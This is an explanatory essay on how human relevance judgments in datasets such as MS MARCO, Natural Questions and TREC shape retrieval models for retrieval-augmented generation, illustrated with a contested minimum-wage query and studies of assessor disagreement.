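# Whose judgments of relevance get built into retrieval models for RAG

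## Retrieval, relevance and what an assistant gets to read

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component fetches passages from a collection of documents, and a language model uses them to answer a question. Lewis, Perez and colleagues named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020). A language model that answers from memory alone cannot easily be updated with new facts or show where an answer came from, and it sometimes invents things. Lewis and colleagues therefore stored facts outside the model, in 21 million chunks of Wikipedia of up to 100 words each, and trained the model to write from the five or ten chunks that scored highest for each question. They could then update the system's answers by replacing the collection with a newer one.

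Anthropic's *Introducing Contextual Retrieval*, a guide for developers, lists customer-support chatbots and legal assistants as typical uses of RAG. For collections under about 200,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), or some 500 pages, it recommends skipping the search and giving the model everything. Larger collections need a retriever, which scores passages against a query and returns the top few. Many retrievers learned their scoring from examples that people or other models had marked as relevant, so those earlier judgments help determine what the language model reads when it answers.

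### From a question to a handful of passages

Before anyone submits a query, the developer cuts each document into passages. In *Retrieval*, OpenAI's guide to its search service, the default passage is 800 tokens long and shares 400 of them with its neighbour. An embedding model then converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with related meanings, and the system stores these lists. When a query arrives, the system embeds it too, finds the passages with the closest embeddings, and adds their text to the language model's prompt.

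A retriever that ranks passages by this kind of closeness is a dense retriever. Lewis and colleagues took theirs from Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, who used two neural networks, one for questions and one for passages, each with an output of 768 numbers. The score of a passage p for a question q is

sim(q, p) = E_Q(q) · E_P(p)

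where E_Q and E_P are the two networks and the dot means: multiply the matching numbers in the two lists and add up the products. The passage's list does not depend on the question, so the system can compute all 21 million of them in advance. Training adjusts the two networks, through an objective known as a contrastive loss, until questions land near the passages labelled relevant to them.

BM25, the older alternative, scores passages by the query words they contain and does not learn from relevance labels. Words that are rare in the collection add more to the score, and each repetition of a word adds less than the one before. BM25 also corrects for passage length.

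Keyword matching and embedding search fail on different queries. OpenAI illustrates the weakness of keyword matching with the query "When did we go to the moon?" A sentence dating the first lunar landing to July 1969 shares no words with the query, yet its embedding is the closest of three, with a similarity of 65%. A sentence about a delicious moon cake shares the most words but has an embedding similarity of only 28%. Anthropic's guide gives an example of the opposite failure, in which a dense retriever given the query "Error code TS-999" may return general material on error codes, while BM25 finds the exact string. Many systems run both methods and merge the results.

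Some systems then add a reranker, a second model that reorders the candidates. An embedding model processes the query and the passage separately, while a reranker processes them together. This takes more computation per passage, so a reranker suits a short list. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Qwen3 Embedding*, built their reranker from a language model. It receives an instruction, the query and the passage, and the score depends on how likely "yes" is, compared with "no", as its next word. Anthropic used a reranker to cut 150 candidates to 20. In its tests, this lowered the share of relevant documents missing from the top 20 from 2.9% to 1.9%. Both figures depend on somebody's list of which documents were relevant.

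A commercial product may chain all of these together. OpenAI's file search tool rewrites the user's query, splits complex queries into several searches, runs keyword and embedding search in parallel and reranks the results. Only a small number of results remain at the end. OpenAI's search service returns at most ten by default, and developers can raise the limit to 50. One of OpenAI's code examples sets the limit at two, which saves time and money but, OpenAI warns, may make the answer worse. Anthropic tried 5, 10 and 20 passages and got the best results with 20.

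### One query, three passages

Suppose a user asks an assistant "does raising the minimum wage cost jobs", and the collection holds three passages on the matter.

One is an encyclopedic overview. It explains the textbook prediction that a wage floor reduces employment, adds that the prediction can fail where employers have the power to set wages, and reports that economists disagree about the evidence.

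Another is the summary of a study that found few job losses. *The Effect of Minimum Wages on Low-Wage Jobs* (Cengiz, Dube and colleagues, 2019) examined 138 state-level increases in the United States between 1979 and 2016. It compared the number of jobs lost below each new minimum with the number added at or just above it. Over five years the two were roughly equal, although there was some decline in jobs in sectors exposed to trade.

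The last summary is of a study that found job losses. In *Modern Difference-in-Differences, Same Old Answer*, Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez (2026) used the same data sources and reached the opposite conclusion, most strongly for restaurants. They object that Cengiz and colleagues divided employment by a population that itself shrinks after a minimum-wage increase, so the ratio can fail to reflect lost jobs. They also object to counting only jobs that pay between $4 below and $5 above the new minimum. Cengiz and colleagues chose that window because they regard employment changes further up the wage scale as spurious, and as the source of misleading results in some conventional studies. A reader who sees only one summary will not learn about this disagreement over method.

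An assistant that receives only the job-loss study, and keeps to its evidence, will answer yes. With only the few-losses study, it will answer that the effect is close to nil. With only the overview, it will answer that economists disagree, perhaps without giving figures. If the system returns two passages, the answer depends just as much on which two. The two studies together show a dispute, while the overview and one study show a general debate with evidence on only one side. None of these answers misreports its sources. The language model may add research it learned about in training, so retrieval doesn't fully determine the reply, but it does determine the starting material. Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, tested systems in this position. Their political questions, including one about the minimum wage, each have a liberal and a conservative answer, and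 the language model receives only the top-ranked document.

Trivial differences can decide which passage ranks higher. The abstract by Cengiz and colleagues uses the word "jobs" three times, while the one by Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez uses "employment" instead. On the abstracts alone, BM25 would raise the first one's score for matching "jobs" and add nothing to the second's, though the word choice has no bearing on whose method is sounder. A dense retriever can connect "employment" with "jobs", but its ranking of the two then depends on what it was trained to place near such questions. Length also matters because the limit applies to passages, so a study held in full text has dozens of chances to be included, compared with one for a study held only as an abstract.

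A narrower question, such as how California's fast-food minimum wage affected employment, still gets an answer that depends on which paper ranks first. In April 2024 the state raised the minimum wage at large fast-food chains to $20 an hour. Clemens, Edwards and colleagues (2025), in *Employment Effects of California's Fast Food Minimum Wage*, estimated that employment fell by about 3.5% after two years. Dube (2026), who also co-wrote the 2019 study, weighted the comparison states to match California's earlier path in *Labor Market Effects of California’s $20 Fast-Food Minimum Wage*. He estimated that employment fell by only 0.04% for each 1% that the policy added to wages, though his 32 estimates range from clearly negative to clearly positive.

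### Four senses of "relevant"

All three minimum-wage passages are relevant to the query in the loosest sense, because they are on the same topic. In a stricter sense, a passage is relevant only if it answers the question. Both studies do, though their answers contradict each other, while a part of the overview that covers the history of wage laws would not.

A passage can also be relevant in the sense of being useful to the person who asked. Three people might type the same words and need different passages. A student may be best served by the overview, a restaurant owner planning next year's hiring may care most about the restaurant estimates, and a legislator's aide may need both studies and the disagreement between them. *Beyond Relevance* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) traces the distinction between topical relevance (matching the topic) and utility (serving the user) to a 1971 paper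 by William Cooper.

RAG has added a fourth sense, usefulness to the language model that writes the answer. Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Specific Utility for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, define it as a difference in accuracy:

u(d; L, q) = Acc(L(q, d)) − Acc(L(q, ∅))

Here L(q, d) is the answer that model L gives to query q with passage d in its prompt, and L(q, ∅) is its answer with no passage. If the difference is above zero, the passage was useful to that model. A passage that a careful person would call excellent evidence can score zero because the model could already answer correctly without it or could not use the text. In experiments with four models, each did best with the passages that had been useful to that particular model, and evidence marked by people was often second best.

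This definition needs a correct answer to check against. The experiments looked for a known answer string in the model's output, and "does raising the minimum wage cost jobs" has no such string. Usefulness to the model is therefore hard to define this way for contested questions, and someone first has to decide what a good answer would contain.

*Is Relevance Propagated from Retriever to Generator in RAG?* (2025) reports only a small positive correlation between a document's topical relevance and its usefulness to the answering model, and the correlation weakened as more documents went into the prompt. Better retrievers still generally led to better answers, so topical relevance has some value.

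A relevance label, the recorded decision that a passage is or is not relevant to a query, usually captures one of the first two senses. The practical reason, according to Zhang, Tang and colleagues, is that an assessor can judge topic from the query and passage alone, whereas usefulness depends on the user's situation, which the assessor cannot see. In datasets of factual questions, a passage often counts as relevant if it contains the answer, which is a mechanical version of the second sense. For three of their five datasets, Karpukhin and colleagues had questions and answers but no suitable labelled passages. They ranked passages with BM25, which does not learn from labels, and labelled the highest-ranked passage that contained the answer as relevant.

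### How labels become scores

Developers also use labels to measure retrievers, and two scores are common in the research. The reciprocal rank is 1 divided by the position of the first relevant passage, so it is 1/3 if that passage comes third. Researchers average it over many queries. The other score, nDCG@10, covers the top ten results and can use grades of relevance as well as yes-or-no labels. A passage at rank i adds its grade divided by log₂(i + 1), so a passage with a grade of 1 adds 1 in first place, 0.63 in second and 0.5 in third. Dividing the total by the total for the best possible order gives a score between 0 and 1.

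Say a retriever ranks the job-loss study first, the overview second and the few-losses study third. The scores for this one ranking depend on which passages carry a "relevant" label:

| Passages labelled relevant | Reciprocal rank | nDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|
| Job-loss study only | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Overview only | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Few-losses study only | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Both studies | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| All three | 1.00 | 1.00 |

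In the fourth row, the two studies contribute 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. The best order would put them first and second, for a total of 1 + 0.63 = 1.63, so the score is 1.5 / 1.63 = 0.92. The retriever did the same thing in every row, but its score ranged from 0.50 to 1.00. In the last row, if all three passages count as equally relevant, every order scores 1, including two orders that would lead an assistant reading only the top passage to opposite answers.

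How a dataset was made can change which kind of retriever looks better. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, Karpukhin and colleagues' dense retriever put a passage containing the answer in the top 20 for 78.4% of questions, against 59.1% for BM25. On SQuAD, BM25 won by 68.8% to 63.2%. The researchers suspect this was partly because SQuAD's assessors wrote their questions while looking at the passage and reused its words, which suits BM25, a formula that counts shared words.

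### Whose decisions

A label is a decision that someone made, under instructions, about a passage that someone or something had already selected. Most passages are never judged. Karpukhin and colleagues trained on questions with one labelled passage each, from a collection of 21,015,324 passages, and the rest could be "viewed as irrelevant by default". Even a small number of labels can change a ranking. Their retriever beat BM25 on Natural Questions with labels for only 1,000 questions.

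Several groups influence what a retrieval model treats as relevant. Search-engine users typed the queries that were logged and later included in datasets such as MS MARCO. A search engine picked the candidate passages, and paid assessors marked some of them as relevant. Dataset builders wrote the assessors' instructions and chose what to keep, and model developers chose which datasets to train on. Language models now generate many of the labels. Few of these people were thinking about an assistant that would answer a question on the minimum wage from two passages. We need measurements to tell how much their judgments affect such an answer. Whether that influence amounts to a choice of values depends partly on the results.

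## Where human relevance labels come from

MS MARCO, the most widely used training set for retrievers, is a collection of Bing queries, web passages and human-written answers that Microsoft first released in 2016. In *The tale of two MS MARCO*, Lassance and Clinchant (2023) compare its role in search research to that of ImageNet, the labelled photo collection widely used to train image-recognition models. Microsoft built MS MARCO to train reading-comprehension systems, which answer questions about a text, and didn't release the files that made it training data for ranking until October 2018. The relevance labels therefore come from people whose task was to write answers, not to judge passages for a search engine.

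### Questions from Bing's users

Bajaj, Campos and colleagues (2016) describe in *MS MARCO* how Microsoft built the dataset by sampling queries that people had sent to Bing or to Cortana, its voice assistant. A classifier trained on human-labelled examples kept the queries in which the user seemed to want a specific answer and discarded others, such as those meant to reach a particular website. This left 1,010,916 questions. Bing's users chose the topics and wording, and the people who labelled the classifier's examples decided what counted as a question.

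Some of the questions are only fragments, because people type "barack obama age" rather than a full sentence. Microsoft's *MSMARCO Passage Ranking*, a guide to the ranking files, lists samples such as "what is a bank transit number", "sanitizer temperature" and "how much can i contribute to nondeductible ira". Bajaj and colleagues found that about 53% of the questions ask for a description and 26% for a number, while the rest ask for a person, a place or some other named thing. Fewer than 2% contain "why". About 7% are yes-or-no questions, a group that would include "does raising the minimum wage cost jobs". A retriever trained on this mix gets many questions that one good passage can answer, and probably few on which good sources conflict.

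### Ten passages from Bing's ranker

For each question, Bing retrieved web documents and software extracted passages from them. Another Bing system then picked and ranked about ten passages to show an assessor. Bajaj and colleagues describe that system only as "state-of-the-art", so outsiders cannot tell what kinds of passages it was trained to rank highly. Assessors could mark a passage as relevant only if this system had picked it. If the ten passages on the minimum wage had included a study that found job losses but none that found few, no assessor could have marked a study of the second kind as relevant.

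The passages Bing retrieved also became the collection that retrievers search in training. Microsoft pooled them across all the questions, which gave 8,841,823 passages from 3,563,535 documents. The dataset's organisers acknowledge, in a text that Lassance and Clinchant quote, that every passage is there because of one of the million original queries. The assessor for any one question saw about ten of these passages, and the rest are unjudged for that question.

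The cut-off at ten also mattered, because a longer list would very likely have produced more labels. Gupta and MacAvaney (2022), in *On Survivorship Bias in MS MARCO*, recovered the order in which assessors had seen the passages. In the development set, which researchers use to check models while building them, 55,542 questions have at least one marked passage. For 8,192 of them, Bing's first passage was marked. Another 4,233 have a label only because the list included a tenth passage.

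### What the assessors marked

Bajaj and colleagues asked the assessors, whom they call editors, to read the question and the passages and to write an answer using only what the passages contained. The assessors also marked the passages they had used. They did not have to mark every passage that would have served, so they could move on after finding and marking one they could use to write the answer. In *Shallow pooling for sparse labels*, Arabzadeh, Vtyurina and colleagues (2021) found no sign that the assessors were encouraged to look for the best passage.

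So a label in MS MARCO records that one person used this passage to write one answer. Microsoft's guide to the ranking files gives a slightly different account, in which assessors marked any passage that could answer the query. If so, a passage they saw and left unmarked probably didn't answer the query, but if they marked only what they used, it may have been just as good as the marked one. Both documents warn that unmarked passages may be relevant.

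When Bajaj and colleagues audited the assessors' work, they saw that assessors sometimes struggled, especially with unfamiliar subjects. One question reads "will I qualify for osap if i'm new in Canada", where OSAP is Ontario's student aid programme. A passage that Bing supplied lists citizens, permanent residents and protected persons as eligible, and the assessor has to work out what this means for somebody who is "new".

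For the minimum wage question, the label would depend on the answer the assessor chose to write. An assessor who wrote that economists disagree would probably mark the encyclopedic overview, while one who wrote "yes" would mark the job-loss study, and both would have followed the instructions. The assessor could also have declared the question unanswerable, and Bajaj and colleagues list conflicting information as a possible reason for doing so. No one has published a count of how many contested questions were labeled unanswerable.

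Little is public about the assessors behind MS MARCO, the field's main training set. Bajaj and colleagues describe them as crowd-sourced and report that Microsoft continuously checked their work against guidelines. Their paper does not include the guidelines or give the assessors' number, country, pay or training. It mentions a datasheet (a standard form for recording how a dataset was made) on the project's website, but Microsoft's page on the ranking tasks does not supply these details. On Hugging Face, a site where developers share datasets, the MS MARCO entry has "More Information Needed" under both annotations and biases.

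### From answers to ranking labels

To make the ranking data, Microsoft counted a passage as relevant to a question if an assessor had marked it as used in the answer. This yielded 532,761 training labels, or about one for each question that had at least one.

Training a retriever also requires examples of passages to rank low, and the assessors had not supplied any. Microsoft ran BM25 for each question to get 1,000 candidate passages, then built triples of a question, a marked passage and an unmarked one. The full file holds nearly 398 million triples. In one, the question is "what fruit is native to australia", the marked passage describes an Australian passion fruit, and the unmarked passage is a bad answer because it describes the kola nut, which is native to Africa. Microsoft concedes in its guide that in other triples the unmarked passage could be more relevant than the marked one,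 but argues that this "shouldn't be an issue" because the task is to rank the marked passages as high as possible.

That defence works for a contest scored with the same labels. It is weaker for a retriever that will choose passages for an assistant, because each such triple trains the retriever to rank a good passage lower.

Microsoft extended the labels again to make a dataset for ranking whole web pages. It transferred each relevant passage's label to the page containing it, assuming that such a page is usually relevant too. But it had collected the text of the pages some time after the passages, and Bajaj and colleagues thought it likely that some of the content had changed in between, so some labels may apply to text that no assessor read.

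### Questions that dropped out

When an assessor finds no answer to a question, they mark no passage, so the question cannot serve as a ranking example. Gupta and MacAvaney found that the ranking data omits 38% of the training questions and 45% of the development questions for this reason. They call this survivorship bias, because anyone who studies only the remaining questions sees a distorted sample of what people asked.

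A review of 150 of the discarded questions, along with the passages the assessors had seen, found only four that were badly formed. In 20 cases, the assessor had overlooked a passage that fully answered the question. In the other 126, the assessor was right that no passage gave a complete answer, though 20 of these had a partial one. Most of the losses therefore came from the short list of passages that Bing supplied, rather than from the assessors or the questions.

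Gupta and MacAvaney then took 50 of the well-formed questions and searched the MS MARCO collection again with four ranking methods. Each method found an answer in its top ten for between 56% and 68% of the questions, and at least one method succeeded for 35 of the 50. The answers were in passages that Bing had picked for other questions. The sample is small, but 35 is a minimum, because all four methods could have missed an answer that was in the collection.

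In the development set, 47% of questions that asked for a number or a description dropped out, compared with 28% of questions about places. The ranking data therefore underrepresent questions that ask for descriptions, the category closest to what people ask an assistant to explain.

To test whether this affects what a model learns, Gupta and MacAvaney simulated a stricter selection. They trained a reranker only on examples in which the marked passage had been Bing's first choice, as if assessors had seen one passage per question. It did significantly worse than the standard version on all four test sets, by up to 9.9% on those with more complete labels. A milder version, which used Bing's top five, did significantly worse on some measures. Because the simulated selection was stricter than the real one, these results are only indirect evidence that a looser selection would have produced better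 models.

### When people prefer an unlabelled passage

Arabzadeh and colleagues tested how good the labelled passages are after noticing that the passages their own system ranked first often looked better. They used the 6,980 development questions on which researchers usually report results. Researchers call the labels for these questions sparse because 6,590 of the questions (94%) have exactly one labelled passage and none has more than four.

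The researchers tested a system that found candidates by keyword and reordered them with two neural rerankers. By early 2021 it had fallen to 30th place on Microsoft's public leaderboard. It ranked the labelled passage first for 1,868 questions and a different passage first for the other 5,112. For each question in the second group, the researchers showed a crowd worker both passages side by side, in random order, and asked which one "best answers the question".

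| Case | Questions | Labelled passage preferred | Other passage preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| System put another passage first; workers compared it with the labelled one | 5,112 | 2,116 (41.4%) | 2,996 (58.6%) |
| System put the labelled passage first; workers compared it with the system's second choice | 1,868 | 1,228 (65.7%) | 640 (34.3%) |

The second row checks the workers' reliability. When the system and the label agreed on a passage, the workers usually chose it too, so they were not choosing at random. If that passage was always the best one, they were wrong about a third of the time. Random errors at that rate pull any preference towards an even split, so the system's choice may have been better more often than the 58.6% in the first row.

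Arabzadeh and colleagues call the system "better than perfect" because people would prefer its first result to the labelled passage more often than the reverse. A ranker that always put the labelled passage first would get the highest possible score on MS MARCO.

A labelled passage can still be relevant when a crowd worker prefers another. For "what are the steps to a waltz dance", the labelled passage gives the leader's steps and refers to a diagram the reader cannot see, while the preferred one explains the basic box step for anyone. For "what is ladder move", the labelled passage is about climbing the career ladder, while the worker preferred one about an instruction in ladder logic, a language for programming industrial machines. Neither the original assessor nor the crowd worker could ask the searcher which meaning they intended.

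The crowd workers are much better documented than Microsoft's assessors. All were in the United States, had completed more than 10,000 tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk and had an approval rate of at least 97%. They earned $2.00 for 13 comparisons, three of which were tests with an obvious answer. The researchers discarded the work of anyone who failed a test. The resulting preferences still come from experienced crowd workers in one country rather than from the people who typed the queries.

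In a follow-up, the researchers took 500 questions and combined the labelled passages for each with the top-ranked passage from each of 12 systems. Workers then compared every pair of passages for each question, and the original labelled passages won 46.6% of their comparisons. The researchers made each question's most preferred passage its new label. Under the new labels, a hypothetical ranker that always put an original labelled passage first had an average reciprocal rank of 0.33, down from 1.

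In *RocketQA*, Qu, Ding and colleagues (2020) found the same gap by a different method. They read unlabeled passages that their retriever had ranked near the top and judged 70% of them relevant. The figure applies only to top-ranked passages, since almost all of the 8.8 million passages are irrelevant to any given question. But these are the passages an assistant would receive, and the ones developers are most likely to pick as hard negatives, which are passages that resemble a good answer but are used in training as examples of a bad one.

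Mackenzie, Petri and Moffat (2021), in *A Sensitivity Analysis of the MSMARCO Passage Collection*, illustrate how labels can miss relevant passages with the query "how long is super bowl game". BM25's first three results all put the event at about four hours, but only the third has a label. For 20 questions, they also listed passages that resembled the labelled one. They judged the second passage on the list to be at least about as good as the labelled one for 16 questions, and the tenth for 14. A passage can be as good as the labelled one without being helpful. For "idaho definition of signed", the labelled passage concerns penalties under real-estate law and the alternative is a staff directory, and the researchers found neither helpful.

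### What sparse labels still teach

In a later paper also titled *MS MARCO*, Craswell, Mitra and colleagues (2021), including some of the dataset's creators, worried that neural models might be learning quirks of these incomplete labels, and that their gains would vanish under a slightly different way of judging relevance. In that case, users would benefit only if their own judgments shared those quirks.

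TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations organised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, provides much fuller relevance labels than MS MARCO. Its assessors grade many passages per question on a four-point scale. In the 2019 round, 43 questions had an average of 215 judgments each, according to Gupta and MacAvaney. Models trained on MS MARCO's sparse labels still showed a large improvement when tested on TREC's labels, so the sparse labels carry a good deal of general information about relevance.

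One explanation is that the errors partly cancel out. Over half a million questions, the passages that assessors happened to use vary, but the features that usable passages share recur. This would explain why a system trained on MS MARCO can pick passages that people like better than the passages labeled relevant. However, averaging does not remove a preference that runs through all the labels, such as one from Bing's ranker or the instructions. TREC's test is also a limited check on such preferences, because its questions came from the same pool of Bing queries and its passages from the same collection.

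### Three datasets built on Wikipedia

Developers often also train on other datasets, including Natural Questions, FEVER (for fact-checking) and MIRACL (for search in 18 languages). Each has its own process for labeling which text is relevant to a query.

| Dataset | Where the query came from | Where the assessor looked | What the assessor recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO | Real Bing queries | About ten web passages chosen by Bing | Passages used in writing an answer |
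| Natural Questions | Real Google queries | One Wikipedia article from Google's top results | The part of the article that holds the answer, and a short answer if possible |
| FEVER | Claims that assessors wrote from much-visited Wikipedia articles | Wikipedia | Sentences that support or refute the claim |
| MIRACL | Questions that assessors wrote after reading an article's first 100 words | Wikipedia passages found by automatic search | Whether each passage is relevant |

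In Natural Questions, as in MS MARCO, strangers typed the queries and a search engine chose what the assessor would see. *ReQA* (2019) explains that a question qualified only if a Wikipedia page appeared in Google's top five results. The assessor received the whole article and highlighted what *Span Selection Pre-training for Question Answering* (2019) calls a long answer, usually a paragraph, list or table. If a few words within it answered the question, the assessor also highlighted those as a short answer. About 36% of the questions got a short answer. *ReQA* kept only questions with a single short answer inside a paragraph, which cut more than 300,000 training questions to about 74,000. Such filters favour questions with brief, definite answers.

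The labels are sparse here too. *Enhancing Retrieval Performance* (2024) reports 307,373 training questions, each answered by one assessor. Five assessors answered each of the 15,672 development and test questions, so differences between assessors are visible in the evaluation data but not in the training data.

For FEVER, assessors wrote the queries themselves, as claims to verify. A passage counts as relevant whether it supports or refutes the claim. If the claim were "raising the minimum wage reduces employment", a passage reporting few job losses would be as relevant as one reporting many. MS MARCO and Natural Questions have no such rule, because their assessors were looking for an answer and could stop at the first one.

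MIRACL's assessors also wrote questions, but they wrote about things they became curious about after reading the opening of a Wikipedia article. Their questions therefore start from what Wikipedia covers rather than from a problem in someone's life. But the assessors judged each candidate passage separately, so MIRACL, unlike MS MARCO, includes passages that a person read and rejected.

In all three datasets, the relevant text always comes from Wikipedia. For the minimum-wage question, that would rule out both economic studies before any assessor saw them, so only the encyclopedic overview could be labeled relevant.

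## How far people disagree about relevance

For most questions in MS MARCO, one assessor's choice became the label. Researchers have known since the 1950s that another assessor would often choose differently. Saracevic (2007), a review of research on relevance, describes an early contest between two methods of indexing documents. Two teams searched the same 15,000 documents for 98 requests, and each team judged for itself which documents were relevant. One team counted 2,200 and the other 1,998, with little overlap between the two sets. Even after the teams met and accepted some of each other's choices, their rate of agreement was only 30.9%, and the contest collapsed. According to Saracevic, evaluators learned never to use more than one assessor per query. The data then contain no disagreement, but the labels still depend on who the assessor was.

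### Low agreement, stable rankings

The TREC evaluations also relied on a single assessor per query, so their organisers needed to know whether such labels could support a fair comparison of search systems. Harter (1996), in *Variations in relevance assessments and the measurement of retrieval effectiveness*, complained that almost no one had studied how disagreement affects these comparisons. Voorhees (2000) then tested this on a larger scale than anyone before, in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*.

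For each of 48 queries, the person who wrote the query judged the documents first. Two other assessors then judged up to 200 of the documents that person had called relevant and 200 of the others. According to slides from NIST, which runs TREC, 14 assessors took part.

Voorhees measured agreement by overlap, which is the number of documents that both assessors call relevant divided by the number that at least one calls relevant. If two assessors each mark ten documents and have six in common, the overlap is 6/14, or 0.43. The original assessors had overlaps of 0.42 and 0.49 with the two other assessors.

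*Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* (2012) points out that these figures are too high for the full set of documents. The sample included about 91% of the documents that the original assessor had called relevant but only about 14% of the rest, so it missed many documents that only the new assessor would have marked relevant. The paper estimates the true overlaps at 0.30 and 0.35.

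Voorhees then ranked 33 search systems with each set of labels and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau. This measure takes every possible pair of systems and checks whether both rankings put them in the same order:

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

Here C is the number of pairs in the same order and D the number in opposite orders. Identical rankings score 1, and unrelated rankings score about 0. The 2012 paper gives Voorhees's average as 0.938, so about 97% of pairs kept their order. In a second test, with 74 systems and assessors from the University of Waterloo, the overlap was 33% and the ranking was again stable. Voorhees concluded that the relative performance of systems is "stable despite marked differences in the relevance judgments".

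The two results are compatible because a strict assessor lowers every system's score, and a system that finds good documents for one person tends to find them for another. Smaller studies from the 1960s onwards had mostly reached the same conclusion, although Scholer (2011) cites later work in which poor assessment distorted some measurements.

### The same test on short web queries

Many of Voorhees's queries came with a written description of what the searcher wanted, and the documents were long news articles. The collections researchers now use to compare retrievers often have bare queries, short passages and several grades of relevance, all of which leave more room for disagreement. Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025) therefore repeated the test in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*. They used the 43 queries from TREC's 2019 Deep Learning track,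 which graded passages as perfectly relevant, highly relevant, related or non-relevant.

Eight academics who work on retrieval did the new judging, with two assigned to each query. They regraded every passage that TREC had rated "related" or better, along with a sample of the others, for an average of 1,125 passages per person. They had TREC's definitions of the four grades but not the grades TREC had given the passages. They could look up unfamiliar subjects, but only on a research search engine, so that they wouldn't come across the original labels.

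The table shows the range across four groups of queries. Parry and colleagues define overlap more broadly than Voorhees did, as the share of all judgments that match. On the four-grade scale, a "highly relevant" rating and a "perfectly relevant" rating count as a mismatch. For the two-grade scale, the researchers merged the four grades into relevant and not relevant. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance. It is 0 when two people agree only as often as they would by chance, and 1 when they always agree.

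| Measure | Original assessor and new assessors | The two new assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap, four grades | 0.11–0.19 | 0.42–0.63 |
| Overlap, two grades | 0.45–0.48 | 0.71–0.89 |
| Cohen's kappa, four grades | 0.11–0.19 | 0.19–0.27 |
| Cohen's kappa, two grades | 0.28–0.31 | 0.34–0.47 |

When relevance was judged on four grades, the new assessors' average overlap with the original assessor was about 0.15. This figure may be unreliable, because the overlap equals Cohen's kappa to two decimals in all four groups. Two different measures are unlikely to match that closely four times, so one set of numbers may be a copying error. The figures for two grades do not have this problem, and they show that the new assessors often disagreed with the original one even about whether a passage was relevant at all.

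Assessors agreed more about what is clearly irrelevant. The new assessors changed the grades of 13% of the 800 passages that TREC had graded non-relevant, and about three-quarters of those moved up only one step, to "related". In an older study that Saracevic describes, master's students rejudged TREC documents. They rejected 25% of those that TREC had called relevant but accepted only 1% of those it had called irrelevant. Most disagreement is therefore about passages with some connection to the query, which are also the ones a retriever is likely to return.

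The new assessors agreed with each other more than with TREC's assessor, and they tended to give lower grades. The gap in agreement looks large when measured by overlap but is modest when measured by kappa. It suggests that some of the disagreement comes from differences between groups of people, or in their working conditions, as well as from differences between individuals.

The ranking of systems again changed little. Kendall's tau averaged 0.897 over many random mixtures of the original and new judgments, so about 95% of pairs of systems kept their order. With only the new judgments, tau was 0.879.

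### A human ceiling

If competent people disagree about relevance, a perfect score on one person's labels is a doubtful goal. Parry and colleagues estimated a more realistic goal by treating the new assessors like search systems. They ranked each query's passages by the average of the two new grades and scored that ranking against TREC's original labels. The ranking scored an nDCG@10 of 0.81, plus or minus about 0.05. Reported scores for the best systems are between 0.78 and 0.80.

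A system could still exceed 0.81 by learning the original assessors' preferences. Parry and colleagues warn that a higher score might come from this, and so no longer be evidence that the system serves other people better. They see this risk because researchers have used the same 43 queries for years to decide which models to build on, and often train new models to imitate the ones that scored well.

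The ceiling applies only to the top of the ranking. In the first 100 results, the human ordering contained 86% of the relevant passages, while four systems contained between 65% and 69%, even after the researchers removed unjudged passages. People were still clearly better at finding all the relevant passages, at least among those TREC had already collected for judging.

The overall tau of 0.897 also includes many older systems that barely moved, such as keyword-based ones. The largest changes were among systems that use a large language model to rank passages, or that learned to rank by copying one (distillation), so the order is least certain among the kind of systems developers now build. A system in which OpenAI's GPT-4o reordered BM25's candidates fell significantly under the new labels, though GPT-4o's position was steadier when a neural retriever supplied the candidates. Parry and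 colleagues think the likely cause is that such models rely too much on the order in which they receive the passages. RankZephyr, a smaller model that learned from larger ones and was trained to counter this weakness, often rose.

### Mistakes, readings and standards

Two assessors can disagree because one made a mistake, because they read the query differently, or because they hold passages to different standards. According to the 2012 paper on assessor disagreement, nobody knew how much each cause contributes, and Parry and colleagues could not fully separate the causes either.

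The best evidence for simple error comes from searches for legal evidence, where assessors work from detailed written guidelines. The 2012 paper cites Grossman and Cormack's review of disputed labels, in which they concluded that the assessor had plainly failed to follow the guidelines in the great majority of cases. However, participants had disputed only the decisions they thought were clearly wrong, so the sample was bound to contain mostly errors. Errors are also harder to identify in labels for bare web queries, because there is no detailed description of the searcher's need to check the labels against. Mistakes make labels less reliable, but they do not favour anyone's needs unless they are more common in labels for some kinds of document than for others.

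Some queries have more than one sensible reading. "Dog day afternoon meaning" could be about a phrase or about the film of that name, and the new assessors found it hard to interpret without context. Those from outside the United States generally had trouble with US-centred queries.

The clearest case is the query "types of dysarthria from cerebral palsy". Dysarthria is difficulty speaking caused by poor control of the speech muscles. One assessor imagined a person whose brother or sister has cerebral palsy and who wants to know how it will affect them in future. Another imagined a medical reader who already knows the terms and needs only the specific types and their link to the condition, and so rejected nearly every passage. Agreement among the three assessors, including TREC's, was barely above chance, with a kappa of 0.06.

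Neither reading is a mistake, but the choice between them determines whose needs the labels represent. If the labels follow the clinician's reading, a passage explaining the condition to a family counts as irrelevant. A retriever trained on many such labels would learn to rank such explanations lower, even though the people who typed the queries may have wanted them.

Assessors who read a query the same way can still set different standards. For "is cdg airport in main paris", both new assessors wanted to know how far the airport is from the city or how long the journey takes. When passages gave neither, one assessor accepted those about the cost of travel and other details of the journey, while the other required at least a statement of where the airport is in relation to Paris. Their agreement (kappa 0.08) was almost as low as for the medical query.

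Assessors also disagreed about passages that make sense only in context. For "do goldfish grow", some passages answered the question but called the fish "it" or "they". Some assessors accepted such passages because the subject was easy to infer, while others insisted that a passage must stand on its own. This helps explain nine cases in which a passage went from non-relevant to perfectly relevant.

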